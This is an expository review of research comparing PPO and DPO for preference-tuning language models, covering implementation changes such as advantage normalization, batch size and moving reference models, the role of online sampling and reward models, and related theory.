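Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote both papers, commented on the debate in his newsletter, Interconnects. His posts are a participant's account, and many of his remarks are not backed by experiments. In *RLHF progress*, from November 2023, he estimated that adding DPO to existing training code took four to six lines of changes. He also attributed much of the breakthrough to the low learning rate, which was 0.0000005 for both Zephyr and Tülu 2. If he was right, many people's DPO runs were also badly tuned in the months before Zephyr.

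PPO took more work to run than DPO. Havrilla and colleagues, who built software for it, called reinforcement learning notoriously brittle to the choice of hyperparameters and noted that generating responses could take ten times as long as computing an update. The trlX documentation for the dialogue example assumed a machine with eight 80-gigabyte A100s, one of them reserved for the reward model. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues were still working out how to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF code from 2019. A small team had good practical reasons to pick DPO, regardless of which method could perform better at its best.

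The data was improving at the same time. Ivison and colleagues found that both instruction and preference datasets had improved significantly within six months. DPO arrived in popular models together with UltraFeedback and, in Zephyr's case, with Mistral 7B, so observers could easily credit DPO with gains that came from the data or the base model. In Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, from December 2023, Lambert credited the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to data and hyperparameter exploration, and thought it partly chance that the breakthrough models used DPO. He had just helped release both models and had little to gain from playing down their algorithm, which makes his account more credible.

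### Companies used PPO while open models used DPO

By early 2024, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and PPO, yet methods like DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks. Xu and colleagues took this puzzle as their starting point.

OpenAI and Anthropic had published papers on RLHF with PPO but said little about their current models. The evidence about those models is mostly Lambert's testimony. In November he had not yet heard of any commercial model trained with DPO, and he knew of at least one company that had tried it and dropped it. In December he added, based on many conversations, that the leading laboratories trained the reward model separately from the policy, which DPO cannot do.

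The open model with the highest AlpacaEval score, Xwin-LM 70B, was trained with PPO. It scored 95.8% in Ivison and colleagues' table, against 95.1% for the DPO-trained Tülu 2. The leaderboards may also have been biased, because GPT-4 had rated the UltraFeedback pairs and then judged the models trained on them. Lambert described this as a hard-to-measure form of contamination.

Unequal implementation effort could explain what remains of the split. A company with experienced staff and plenty of compute could get PPO close to its best performance, while a university group with a few weeks and borrowed code could not, so both could be right about which method worked better for them. But companies also had private human preference data, broader goals than a chat benchmark and systems already built around PPO, and any of these could have kept them from switching. Nothing published in 2023 is enough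 to tell these explanations apart.

A few comparisons from late 2023 did favour PPO or its relatives, but this time the unequal setups disadvantaged DPO. The developers of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, found that methods which sample during training gave strong results once well tuned, while a preliminary DPO run brought no significant gain. Their starting model had already gone through another form of preference training, which may have left little for DPO to improve. Nvidia found a slight edge for PPO on its HelpSteer data, but it trained DPO with a learning rate of 0.000009, 18 times the rate that had worked for Zephyr. Lambert considered neither result conclusive and asked for direct comparisons with shared code and detailed settings. Xu and colleagues published such a comparison in April 2024, in which a more carefully built PPO outperformed DPO.

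## What changed when PPO was implemented with more care?

In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2024, Xu and colleagues gave two explanations for PPO's poor academic results: PPO's implementation needed three changes, and DPO had a weakness of its own. With those changes, they wrote in their abstract, PPO was "able to surpass other alignment methods in all cases".

The researchers used four datasets. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dialogue data on which Rafailov and colleagues had given up on PPO. SafeRLHF also contains dialogues, but with separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. APPS is a collection of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level, and CodeContest holds harder problems from programming competitions. On both programming datasets, the reward came from running the model's program against tests, so those experiments are RLVR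 rather than RLHF. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, and Code Llama models with up to 34 billion parameters on the programming problems. They released their PPO code as ReaLHF, which can train models with 70 billion parameters.

They also tried an iterative version of DPO. The current model writes new responses, a reward model or a set of tests ranks them, the model is trained with DPO on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. Like PPO, iterative DPO trains the model on its own fresh output, but it keeps DPO's loss.

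### Three changes to PPO

The first change, advantage normalization, comes just before the policy update. The program subtracts the batch's mean advantage $\bar A$ from every advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation $\sigma_A$:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{A_t - \bar A}{\sigma_A}$$

On hard problems where most attempts fail, the critic may overestimate the reward the model will get. Nearly all the advantages are then negative, and PPO makes almost everything the model wrote less likely, including its better attempts. Subtracting the batch mean from the advantages makes those better attempts more likely instead. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates at a similar scale when the advantages grow or shrink during training.

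The second change was a larger batch. Xu and colleagues recommend at least 512 responses, and found that going from 64 to 512 on APPS raised the pass rate by about 10%. Random noise in the average update shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so using eight times as many responses cuts the noise by a factor of about 2.8. Large batches matter even more when success is rare. If 2% of a model's programs pass the tests, 27% of batches of 64 contain no passing program, while almost every batch of 512 contains several.

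These two changes probably help each other, because the mean and standard deviation are estimated from the batch. Take a batch of 64 programs of equal length for which the critic predicts the same reward. A passing program gets a normalized advantage of 7.9 if it is the only one to pass, but 4.5 if two others pass as well, so its effect on the update depends heavily on the rest of the batch. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which introduced a critic-free method built on this kind of normalization, argues that with around 1,000 responses the two statistics are nearly constant and the distortion they cause almost disappears.

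The third change concerns the reference model. In standard PPO it stays fixed, so the KL penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards its starting point, however much the policy has improved. Xu and colleagues instead updated the reference model's parameters as an exponential moving average of the policy's:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

If the policy moves by the same small amount at every update, the reference model eventually trails it by $1/(1-\eta)$ updates. With $\eta = 0.992$, that is 125 updates. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves instead of how far it can move in total.

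OpenAI had used some of this in InstructGPT two years earlier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives a batch size of 512, so the advice on batches brought academic PPO closer to industrial practice. Xu and colleagues also cite InstructGPT for the moving reference model, but the citation looks doubtful. According to the InstructGPT appendix, OpenAI computed the KL penalty with the initial models and applied moving averages, with a decay rate of 0.992, to "the weights". This most naturally means that OpenAI averaged the policy's weights and left the reference model fixed. If so, Xu and colleagues may have created a new variant of PPO partly because the appendix was ambiguous.

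The moving reference has some independent support. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, used one with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose from 50.8% to 53.9%. They also changed how they estimated the KL penalty, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the moving reference.

Advantage normalization is more contested. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) calls it fundamentally problematic. As a policy approaches its best performance, its advantages should shrink towards zero, so that the updates fade out and the policy stays good. Normalization prevents this. If the remaining advantages have a standard deviation of 0.01 and are mostly critic error, dividing by 0.01 makes that error a hundred times larger. Subtracting the mean can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one, and PPO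 then makes a response less likely even though it did better than expected.

Qi and colleagues tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. Removing normalization left the training reward about the same and reduced overfitting, as measured on a separate competition exam. On a training set of about 40,300 problems, which the model was far from mastering, removal brought only modest gains. A 34-billion-parameter model that solves fewer than half of the introductory APPS problems is also far from its best, so the two findings are compatible. Qi and colleagues had also replaced PPO's clipping rule and changed their critic before they removed normalization. A step that made one PPO implementation work can be unhelpful in another, so it is hard to specify a single "correct" PPO as a common baseline.

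### The ranking reverses on APPS

Xu and colleagues added the three changes one after another and measured each version. The table lists, in order, the 34-billion-parameter model's scores on introductory APPS problems, along with scores for the SFT model and iterative DPO.

| Model | Pass@5 | Lead over iterative DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 18.0% | −16.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 0 |
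| PPO with advantage normalization | 38.1% | +3.9 |
| SFT | 38.6% | +4.4 |
| PPO with larger batches as well | 42.3% | +8.1 |
| PPO with a moving reference model as well | 44.4% | +10.2 |

Plain PPO loses to iterative DPO by 16 points, but adding advantage normalization alone reverses that result. Many programmers would consider this line or two of code a minor detail, but it accounts for 20.1 of the 26.4 points that PPO gained.

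With advantage normalization, PPO beats iterative DPO on these problems but still scores half a point below the SFT model it started from. It clearly improves on the SFT model only with larger batches.

Xu and colleagues added their changes in only one order, which limits what the ablation can show, whereas Engstrom and colleagues tried every combination of their refinements. Large batches, the second step, might have fixed much of what was wrong with plain PPO even without normalization, and would then look like the important change. The changes together account for the 26.4 points, but how much each contributed is less certain.

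### Results on the other tasks

The standard measure on CodeContest is 10@1k, in which the model writes 1,000 programs for each problem and submits ten, and the problem counts as solved if any of the ten works. The 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of the test problems, a record. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter system from 2022, had solved 16.4%, but the difference is weak evidence about the algorithms because the PPO model was trained from Code Llama, a newer and differently trained base model. Among the models trained from Code Llama, PPO came first, ahead of SFT and iterative DPO, and ordinary DPO scored 0%.

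PPO's advantage on programming also depended on the size of the model. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO did not beat SFT. The weaker model may have written too few working programs for PPO to learn from, or the settings that suited the 34-billion-parameter model may not have suited the smaller one. The claim that PPO beat other alignment methods "in all cases" is therefore true only if SFT isn't counted as one of them. A team with a 7-billion-parameter model would have had no reason to use PPO.

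On SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues scored each model's helpfulness, harmfulness and safety rate with evaluation models released by the dataset's creators. They tried several ways to improve DPO. They first gave the starting model an extra round of SFT on the dataset's safe responses, which improved DPO's results. Next they removed the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and then also the pairs in which both were safe. Separately, they ran four rounds of iterative DPO.

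With only the first of the two filters, the DPO model was far more helpful but had a lower safety rate. Adding the second raised the safety rate but made the model much less helpful. Xu and colleagues warn that filtering throws away some high-quality data. Their main comparison used the safer, less helpful model to represent DPO.

That choice is defensible for a dataset about safety, but it affects how large PPO's lead appears. PPO beat the chosen DPO model on helpfulness by a wide margin, and much of that margin comes from the second filter. A fairer presentation would have shown both DPO models beside PPO, because a method that trades helpfulness for safety can do so to different degrees. PPO's high safety rate suggests it would still have been safer than either DPO model.

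### Does DPO have a weakness that tuning cannot fix?

Xu and colleagues' second explanation is that the DPO loss adjusts the probabilities of responses in its dataset but does not control what happens to the others. Their example has one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset contains a single pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$, so $y_3$ is unrated.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
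| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A policy that DPO allows | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward model's scores | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Since the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same probability, DPO's loss reduces to

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities. That ratio is 100 for a policy with probabilities of 0.9, 0.009 and 0.091, and also for one with 0.1, 0.001 and 0.899. With $\beta = 0.1$, both policies have a loss of 0.49, although the second gives the unrated response, $y_3$, about 90% of the time. As the probability of $y_2$ goes to zero, the loss reaches its minimum no matter where the rest of the probability goes.

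PPO can have the same problem at the reward-model stage. The reward model has never seen $y_3$ either, and in the example it wrongly gives $y_3$ the highest score, 10. The KL penalty prevents PPO from exploiting this mistake. As in DPO's derivation, the policy that maximizes the objective scales each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so $y_3$, which has a reference probability of zero, stays at zero. $y_1$ gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much probability as $y_2$, so the resulting policy is very close to the best one.

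The paper's theorem generalizes the example. Every policy that could result from fitting a reward model and then maximizing PPO's objective also minimizes DPO's loss, but so do some bad policies that PPO could never produce.

The theorem is correct, but the gap it describes depends on that exact zero. Language models give every response a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference model gave $y_3$ a probability of one in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same faulty reward model, the best policy under PPO's objective would weight that by $e^{100}$ and almost always answer $y_3$. When the reference model rules nothing out, the two sets of policies are the same. Any policy $\pi$ that DPO might reach can be written as the reference model reweighted by the reward $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. That reward fits the preference pairs as well as $\pi$ does, so a flexible enough reward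 model might learn it, and PPO would then aim for $\pi$.

In practice, the way PPO trains probably protects it from exploiting the reward model's mistake on $y_3$. PPO learns only from responses that the current policy generates, so a policy that produces $y_3$ once in a million tries will seldom be rewarded for it. The reward model may also score unfamiliar responses reasonably, because it has learned from thousands of other pairs. Whether DPO drifts towards unrated responses also depends on the course of training, and the theorem covers only the end points.

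There is some evidence that DPO does drift toward responses outside its training data. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) trained DPO 100 times, with different seeds, on a toy problem small enough to track every possible sequence. On average, some probability moved to sequences outside the data. They also note that in real language models trained with DPO, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses usually fall. Because probabilities must sum to one, other responses must become more likely.

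Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF results fit this account. DPO did better after an extra round of SFT on the dataset's safe responses, which brings the reference model closer to the data. But training a model to imitate safe answers should make it safer whatever DPO's weaknesses are, so the improvement could have occurred even if their explanation were wrong.

### How close was DPO to its best?

The researchers in this study set out to improve PPO and used DPO as the baseline. DPO's weaker results therefore need the same scrutiny that PPO's needed in Rafailov and colleagues' paper.

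Running DPO with a learning rate close to zero returns almost exactly the starting model, so the best DPO score can't be much below that model's score. On introductory APPS problems, iterative DPO scored 34.2% and SFT scored 38.6%. If both DPO and PPO started from that SFT model, iterative DPO fell at least 4.4 points short of what it could have reached, which accounts for at least that much of the improved PPO's 10.2-point lead. The remaining 5.8 points could be a real difference between the methods, or better settings for DPO could reduce them.

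By the same reasoning, the 0% on CodeContest shows that this DPO run failed, but it is almost useless as a measure of how well DPO could do on such problems. The SFT model solved some of them, so DPO training destroyed an ability the model already had. Small changes can do this to long, exact outputs. If every token in a 300-token program becomes 5% less likely, the whole program becomes about five million times less likely. The cause could be a learning rate that was too high, too many passes over the data, a bug, or the drift that Xu and colleagues describe.

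Other researchers have trained working code models with DPO. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024), an SFT model solved 15.4% of APPS problems overall, and versions trained further with DPO solved between 16.3% and 18.0%. The gains came mainly from the interview and competition levels. On introductory problems, the score fell from 37.8% to 36.2% with one DPO version and rose to 39.2% with others. *CodeDPO* (2024) applied DPO after SFT to a 6.7-billion-parameter model, which then scored 83.5% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short functions. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), a DPO baseline trained on pairs of passing and failing programs scored 81.7% on the same benchmark. Its experiments used a learning rate of 0.0000005, the same low rate that had worked for Zephyr.

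HumanEval is much easier than CodeContest, and none of these models is the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, so the results can't show how DPO would have scored in Xu and colleagues' tests. They do undermine the broader claim in Xu and colleagues' conference slides that DPO usually fails on hard tasks like code generation. In the slides, the researchers advise DPO users to run SFT on the preferred responses first, choose their data carefully and generate fresh pairs, but they give no advice about β or about the learning rate, which Lambert had stressed a few months earlier.

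DPO can also use one of PPO's three improvements, updating the reference model during training, because nothing in DPO's loss requires that model to stay fixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues either blended some of the policy's parameters into the reference model at every step or replaced it with the current policy at regular intervals. On the Reddit summarization task, with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, updating the reference model improved DPO's win rate by 8.4%. On general chat benchmarks with Llama 3, the gain was as large as 9.5 points. In their toy problem, it also reduced the drift towards unseen responses.

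Gorbatovski and colleagues' paper appeared in April 2024, the same month as the first version of Xu and colleagues' paper, so neither group could have built on the other's results. Still, Xu and colleagues compared PPO with a moving reference model to DPO with a fixed one. This difference probably didn't decide the outcome on APPS, because PPO scored 42.3% even without the moving reference, 8.1 points above iterative DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured DPO's gains from a moving reference on chat and summarization, where it could matter more.

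### Plain PPO already won on dialogue

Better implementation explains very little of PPO's lead over DPO on HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues scored the responses with the OpenAssistant project's reward model. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and plain PPO 0.706. All four versions of PPO scored between 0.70 and 0.72, so the three changes together added less than 0.015. They may matter less in dialogue than in programming because a slightly worse answer still gets most of the reward, while a program with one wrong line gets none.

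PPO's lead over DPO on this dataset must therefore come from something else, such as a poorly tuned DPO, the loss function or the information each method uses. Iterative DPO, which keeps DPO's loss but adds fresh responses and a reward model, closed about 70% of the gap between ordinary DPO and plain PPO. So most of PPO's lead on dialogue may come from the information it uses. Ivison and colleagues tested this possibility directly in June 2024.

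## Does PPO's lead over DPO come from the algorithm or from its extra inputs?

PPO and DPO can start from the same preference pairs, but PPO also uses a reward model, fresh responses from the current model and far more compute. Even if both were implemented and tuned perfectly, PPO could outperform DPO because of these extra inputs rather than its clipped update or its critic.

### The same preference pairs for both methods

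Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, gave both methods the same labelled data. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model on five preference datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. They ran 11 benchmarks, grouped them into six categories and averaged the category scores. The starting SFT model scored 56.8.

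| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. It is still small relative to the noise. An appendix reports another PPO run with the UltraFeedback setup that scored 61.7, half a point below the main result.

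On average, PPO scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Some of these averages depend heavily on one dataset. With the Chatbot Arena data, PPO scored 79.4 on safety and DPO 67.3, but across the other four datasets PPO's safety score averaged 0.2 points lower than DPO's. Most of the gap in truthfulness came from Nectar, and with UltraFeedback PPO was more truthful than DPO. So the results don't support a general claim that PPO makes models safer or less truthful.

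The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Switching DPO's training data from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback raised its score by 3.2 points, more than four times PPO's average lead over DPO. In a wider test that used DPO with 14 datasets, the best dataset raised truthfulness and instruction following by more than 8 points over SFT.

Ivison and colleagues tuned both algorithms in pilot runs. For DPO, they tried three values of β and three learning rates, and chose Zephyr's settings. For PPO, they tried four strengths of KL penalty, several batch sizes and different training lengths. DPO was therefore probably closer to its best performance here than in Xu and colleagues' study. PPO may also have fallen short of its best, since it ran with batches of 64, far below the 512 that Xu and colleagues recommended.

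The best KL penalty depended on the reward model. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the overall score dropped sharply as the penalty got weaker, but with a 70-billion-parameter one, PPO did well under a weaker penalty. The weakest penalty gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, even though it hurt performance in mathematics. Anyone who tuned PPO on that benchmark alone would have picked a setting that made the model worse overall.

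PPO can also benefit from a larger reward model, which standard DPO cannot use. Picking the best of 16 responses with the larger reward model instead of the smaller one raised the average test score from 56.9 to 61.1. Using it in PPO training raised the overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8, though accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 53% to 58%. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, DPO scored 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter one scored 65.8. More than half of the 1.7-point gap between DPO and the best PPO model therefore came from the larger reward model.

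PPO used far more compute than DPO, taking three days plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. PPO spent more than 95% of its training time generating responses, so Ivison and colleagues tried to save time by generating 512 at once and using them for eight successive updates. The later updates therefore used responses written by an earlier version of the model. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost exactly DPO's 61.0. The 0.6-point drop could be chance, but it suggests that PPO's lead depended on training with responses from the current model.

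### Fresh responses with the loss held fixed

A cleaner test keeps the loss the same and changes only where the responses come from. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training uses responses the current model has just written, labeled by a reward or preference model.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran this test with IPO, a close relative of DPO. DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses, whereas IPO aims for a fixed gap $\tau$ by minimizing

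$$\big[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r) - \tau\,\big]^2$$

where $g$ is the same log ratio as in DPO. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human raters, both labelling the data and judging the results. The policies and the preference model used in online training had 770 million parameters each.

The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. This result is more convincing because the researchers tuned offline training more. They varied its learning rate, β and number of steps, and used one fixed configuration for online training, although that configuration drew on earlier work with extensive tuning for the summarization task.

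Online training also produces a wider range of responses, which might be its real advantage. To check, Tang and colleagues saved every response and label from the online runs and trained offline on them in random order, since the original order would have reproduced the online run. Training on the shuffled data barely improved on ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to online training. So the preference model's labels and the wider range of responses aren't enough by themselves, and it also matters that the model trains on responses close to what it would currently write.

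Responses from the finished online model didn't help offline training much either, despite their high quality. Data similar to the SFT model's own responses worked better. Shuffling the online data slightly did no harm, so the responses apparently don't have to come from the very latest version of the model.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how recent the model generating the training responses needs to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, and varied how many updates they made before using the newest model to generate responses. Every method used the same check, so DPO had the same source of reward as the others.

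| Training | Updates between switches | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Offline DPO | Never switches | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 |

Switching from offline to online DPO raised the Math500 score by 5.0 points, while switching from online DPO to GRPO lowered it by 0.6. The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the 0.6-point drop could easily be noise. These standard errors reflect only repeated sampling of answers, not repeated training, so the real uncertainty is larger.

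Fresh responses again made a large difference when training used a reward model and ordinary user requests. Online DPO and GRPO both beat offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, whether the judge was GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, offline DPO won 53.2%, online DPO 83.1% and GRPO 75.2%. On Arena-Hard, the ranking of the two online methods depended on the judge. With GPT-4o, GRPO scored 54.3, online DPO 50.4 and offline DPO 38.2, but with GPT-4, online DPO was ahead of GRPO.

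Online DPO also needed some engineering. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, and found that raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer, made this less common. Someone who ran online DPO as a baseline without that change might have blamed the algorithm for the divergence. They also tested GRPO rather than PPO, which has a critic and might do better or worse.

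### Why a reward model helps without new preferences

It is odd that using a reward model helps at all. People, or a stand-in for them, compared the responses in these offline datasets once. A reward model fitted to those comparisons adds no information about what people want, and neither do its labels for new responses.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two-stage procedure and DPO arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. So if one method outperforms the other in practice, at least one of these assumptions must have failed.

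The researchers then compared online and offline DPO on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using the same loss and hyperparameters for both. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new preference pair. The researchers spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO and got much higher scores from it than earlier papers had. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO still led by 10 to 12 points, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less preference data.

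"Online" is a bit loose here, because the model wrote all its summaries before the round of training began. The gain came from replacing the dataset's summaries, which various other models had written, with the model's own and labeling those with a reward model. It can't have come from refreshing the summaries at every step.

Another experiment helps separate these two changes. Swamy and colleagues built a preference dataset only from the SFT model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO then did only about as well as offline DPO when both started from the SFT model. This suggests that much of the original lead came from training on the model's own responses. But a further online round, starting from the finished DPO model, improved the win rate.

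Swamy and colleagues explain the remaining benefit by the difference between judging summaries and writing them. A reward model only has to recognize a good summary, while a DPO model has to learn how each token affects everything that could follow. When recognizing a good summary is simpler, a reward model can learn to do it from fewer preference pairs, and reinforcement learning can then train a model to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. Consistent with this, their reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO models trained on the same pairs.

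If they are right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this on two such tasks. On the first, writing two-word summaries, online DPO gained about one point at most. On the second, they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a specific human summary. A judge would need to know that summary and could just as easily copy it out. Online DPO gained nothing on this task, even though there was still room to improve, since a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

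The ROUGE-L result is the stronger of the two because two-word summaries leave less room for the model's own responses to differ from those in the dataset. We would therefore expect a small gain on two-word summaries even if fresh responses were the explanation.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) separated the effect of the reward model from that of fresh responses more directly. The study trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF prompts and responses. A larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences. The paper's method, DP3O, first fits a separate preference model to the pairs. It then trains the policy on the same pairs, without generating new responses, but replaces the label "A beat B" with a probability such as 70%, based partly on the preference model's prediction.

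| Method | Separate preference model | New responses | Average win rate | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | No | 63.3% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | Yes | No | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | Yes | Yes | 72.7% | 2.67 |

Here the separate model accounts for about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. The abstract describes DP3O's performance as "comparable to iterative DPO", which is generous given that it is 4.7 points behind. The estimate of half is uncertain because all methods shared a learning rate that may have suited some better than others, and because DP3O was the researchers' own method.

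A reward model can also make results worse. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the preference labels, offline DPO's win rate fell to 37.6% and iterative DPO's fell to 11.3%. The preference model had learned little from such noisy labels, and iterative DPO trained on its predictions as if they were correct. *CroCo* (2026) describes a milder failure on Danish tasks with a 9-billion-parameter model. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 of the starting point. The paper attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases, though poor settings for online DPO could produce a similar result.

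### What the theory predicts

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out which approach should perform better when a model is too limited to represent the right answer. They assumed unlimited data and perfect optimization, so poor tuning can't affect the comparison.

| What is too limited | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Neither model | RLHF and DPO tie |
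| The policy only | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online sampling need not close the gap |
| The reward model only | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Both, in equivalent ways | RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |

"RLHF" here means fitting a reward model and then finding the best policy for it, with PPO or any other optimizer. The researchers tested two cases with GPT-2-large, using three seeds. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, but DPO did better when they weakened the reward model instead.

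The theory also gives RLHF an advantage when data is limited. In a constructed two-token task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the first token's reward, the reward model's error can shrink like $k \log d / n$ for $n$ preference pairs. DPO's error can shrink no faster than $d/n$ once there are enough pairs, because its policy must also account for what might come after the first token, which involves the other features. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so DPO needs roughly 14 times as many pairs, ignoring constants.

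That figure is better treated as an illustration than a forecast. It relies on a reward-model estimator that limits the number of features used, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do. The version of this estimator that is practical to compute also has a weaker guarantee.

Shi and colleagues also use their theory to reinterpret earlier results, with mixed success. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment to a weak reward model. But DPO also beat the PPO runs that trained on the true reward, which a theory that assumes perfect optimization can't explain.

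### A lead small enough for tuning to reverse

Five months after Ivison and colleagues' study, *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes Tülu 2's successor, reported the opposite result. In an early test on UltraFeedback, one DPO run scored 55.2 and two PPO runs scored 54.5 and 55.5. Six runs of length-normalized DPO, which adjusts for the length of each response, scored between 46.8 and 57.3, and the developers chose this variant.

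Its best run beat PPO's best by 1.8 points, but it had three times as many runs. If you picked two of its six runs at random and kept the better one, you would get 56.1 on average, and the lead would shrink to 0.6 points. This is only a rough correction, because the developers didn't pick their settings at random. Still, the best and worst settings of one method differ by 10.5 points, far more than the methods' best runs differ from each other.

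A more careful comparison later in development used the same prompts for PPO and DPO. PPO again scored slightly lower than DPO, in what the developers call a "non-tuned setup". They varied PPO's KL penalty and learning-rate warm-up, but trained the reward model only once and didn't try to improve it. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. The developers thought more tuning or compute might well raise PPO's score.

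DPO had another advantage, which a list of hyperparameters wouldn't show. Because PPO took so much compute, the team ran most of its preference-tuning experiments with DPO, including those that decided which preference data to use. The dataset was therefore partly tuned to DPO before the comparison began. Data mattered so much in Ivison and colleagues' study that this could easily outweigh a lead of a point or less.

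### Does online sampling belong to the algorithm?

One position is that PPO's lead comes from the algorithm, because sampling fresh responses is part of PPO. There is no obvious way to run PPO on a fixed dataset, and avoiding sampling is much of DPO's appeal. A team choosing between the two methods is also choosing whether to sample, so the comparison should credit PPO with any gain from fresh responses and count the extra training time against it. On this view, PPO did beat DPO in Ivison and colleagues' study, by 0.7 points on average, though it took about nine times as long to train on UltraFeedback.

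The other position treats sampling as separate from the algorithm. DPO's loss doesn't require a fixed dataset, and online DPO works, so a test of PPO's update rule should give both methods the same reward model and equally fresh responses. Most of PPO's lead may then disappear. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, GRPO, a close relative of PPO, did no better than online DPO.

| What both sides share | Comparison | Result |
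|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Ivison and colleagues: PPO and offline DPO | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
| Preference pairs and a reward model, but only PPO samples continuously | Xu and colleagues: PPO and iterative DPO on dialogue | PPO ahead, 0.706 to 0.678 |
| Reward and fully fresh responses | Lanchantin and colleagues: GRPO and online DPO on Math500 | DPO ahead by 0.6 points, within the noise |

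The second position is the right one for explaining why a method won. But online DPO needs a source of rewards and a system for generating responses during training, so it loses much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive. We also can't infer much from an online DPO result about the offline version, which is what most people mean by "DPO".

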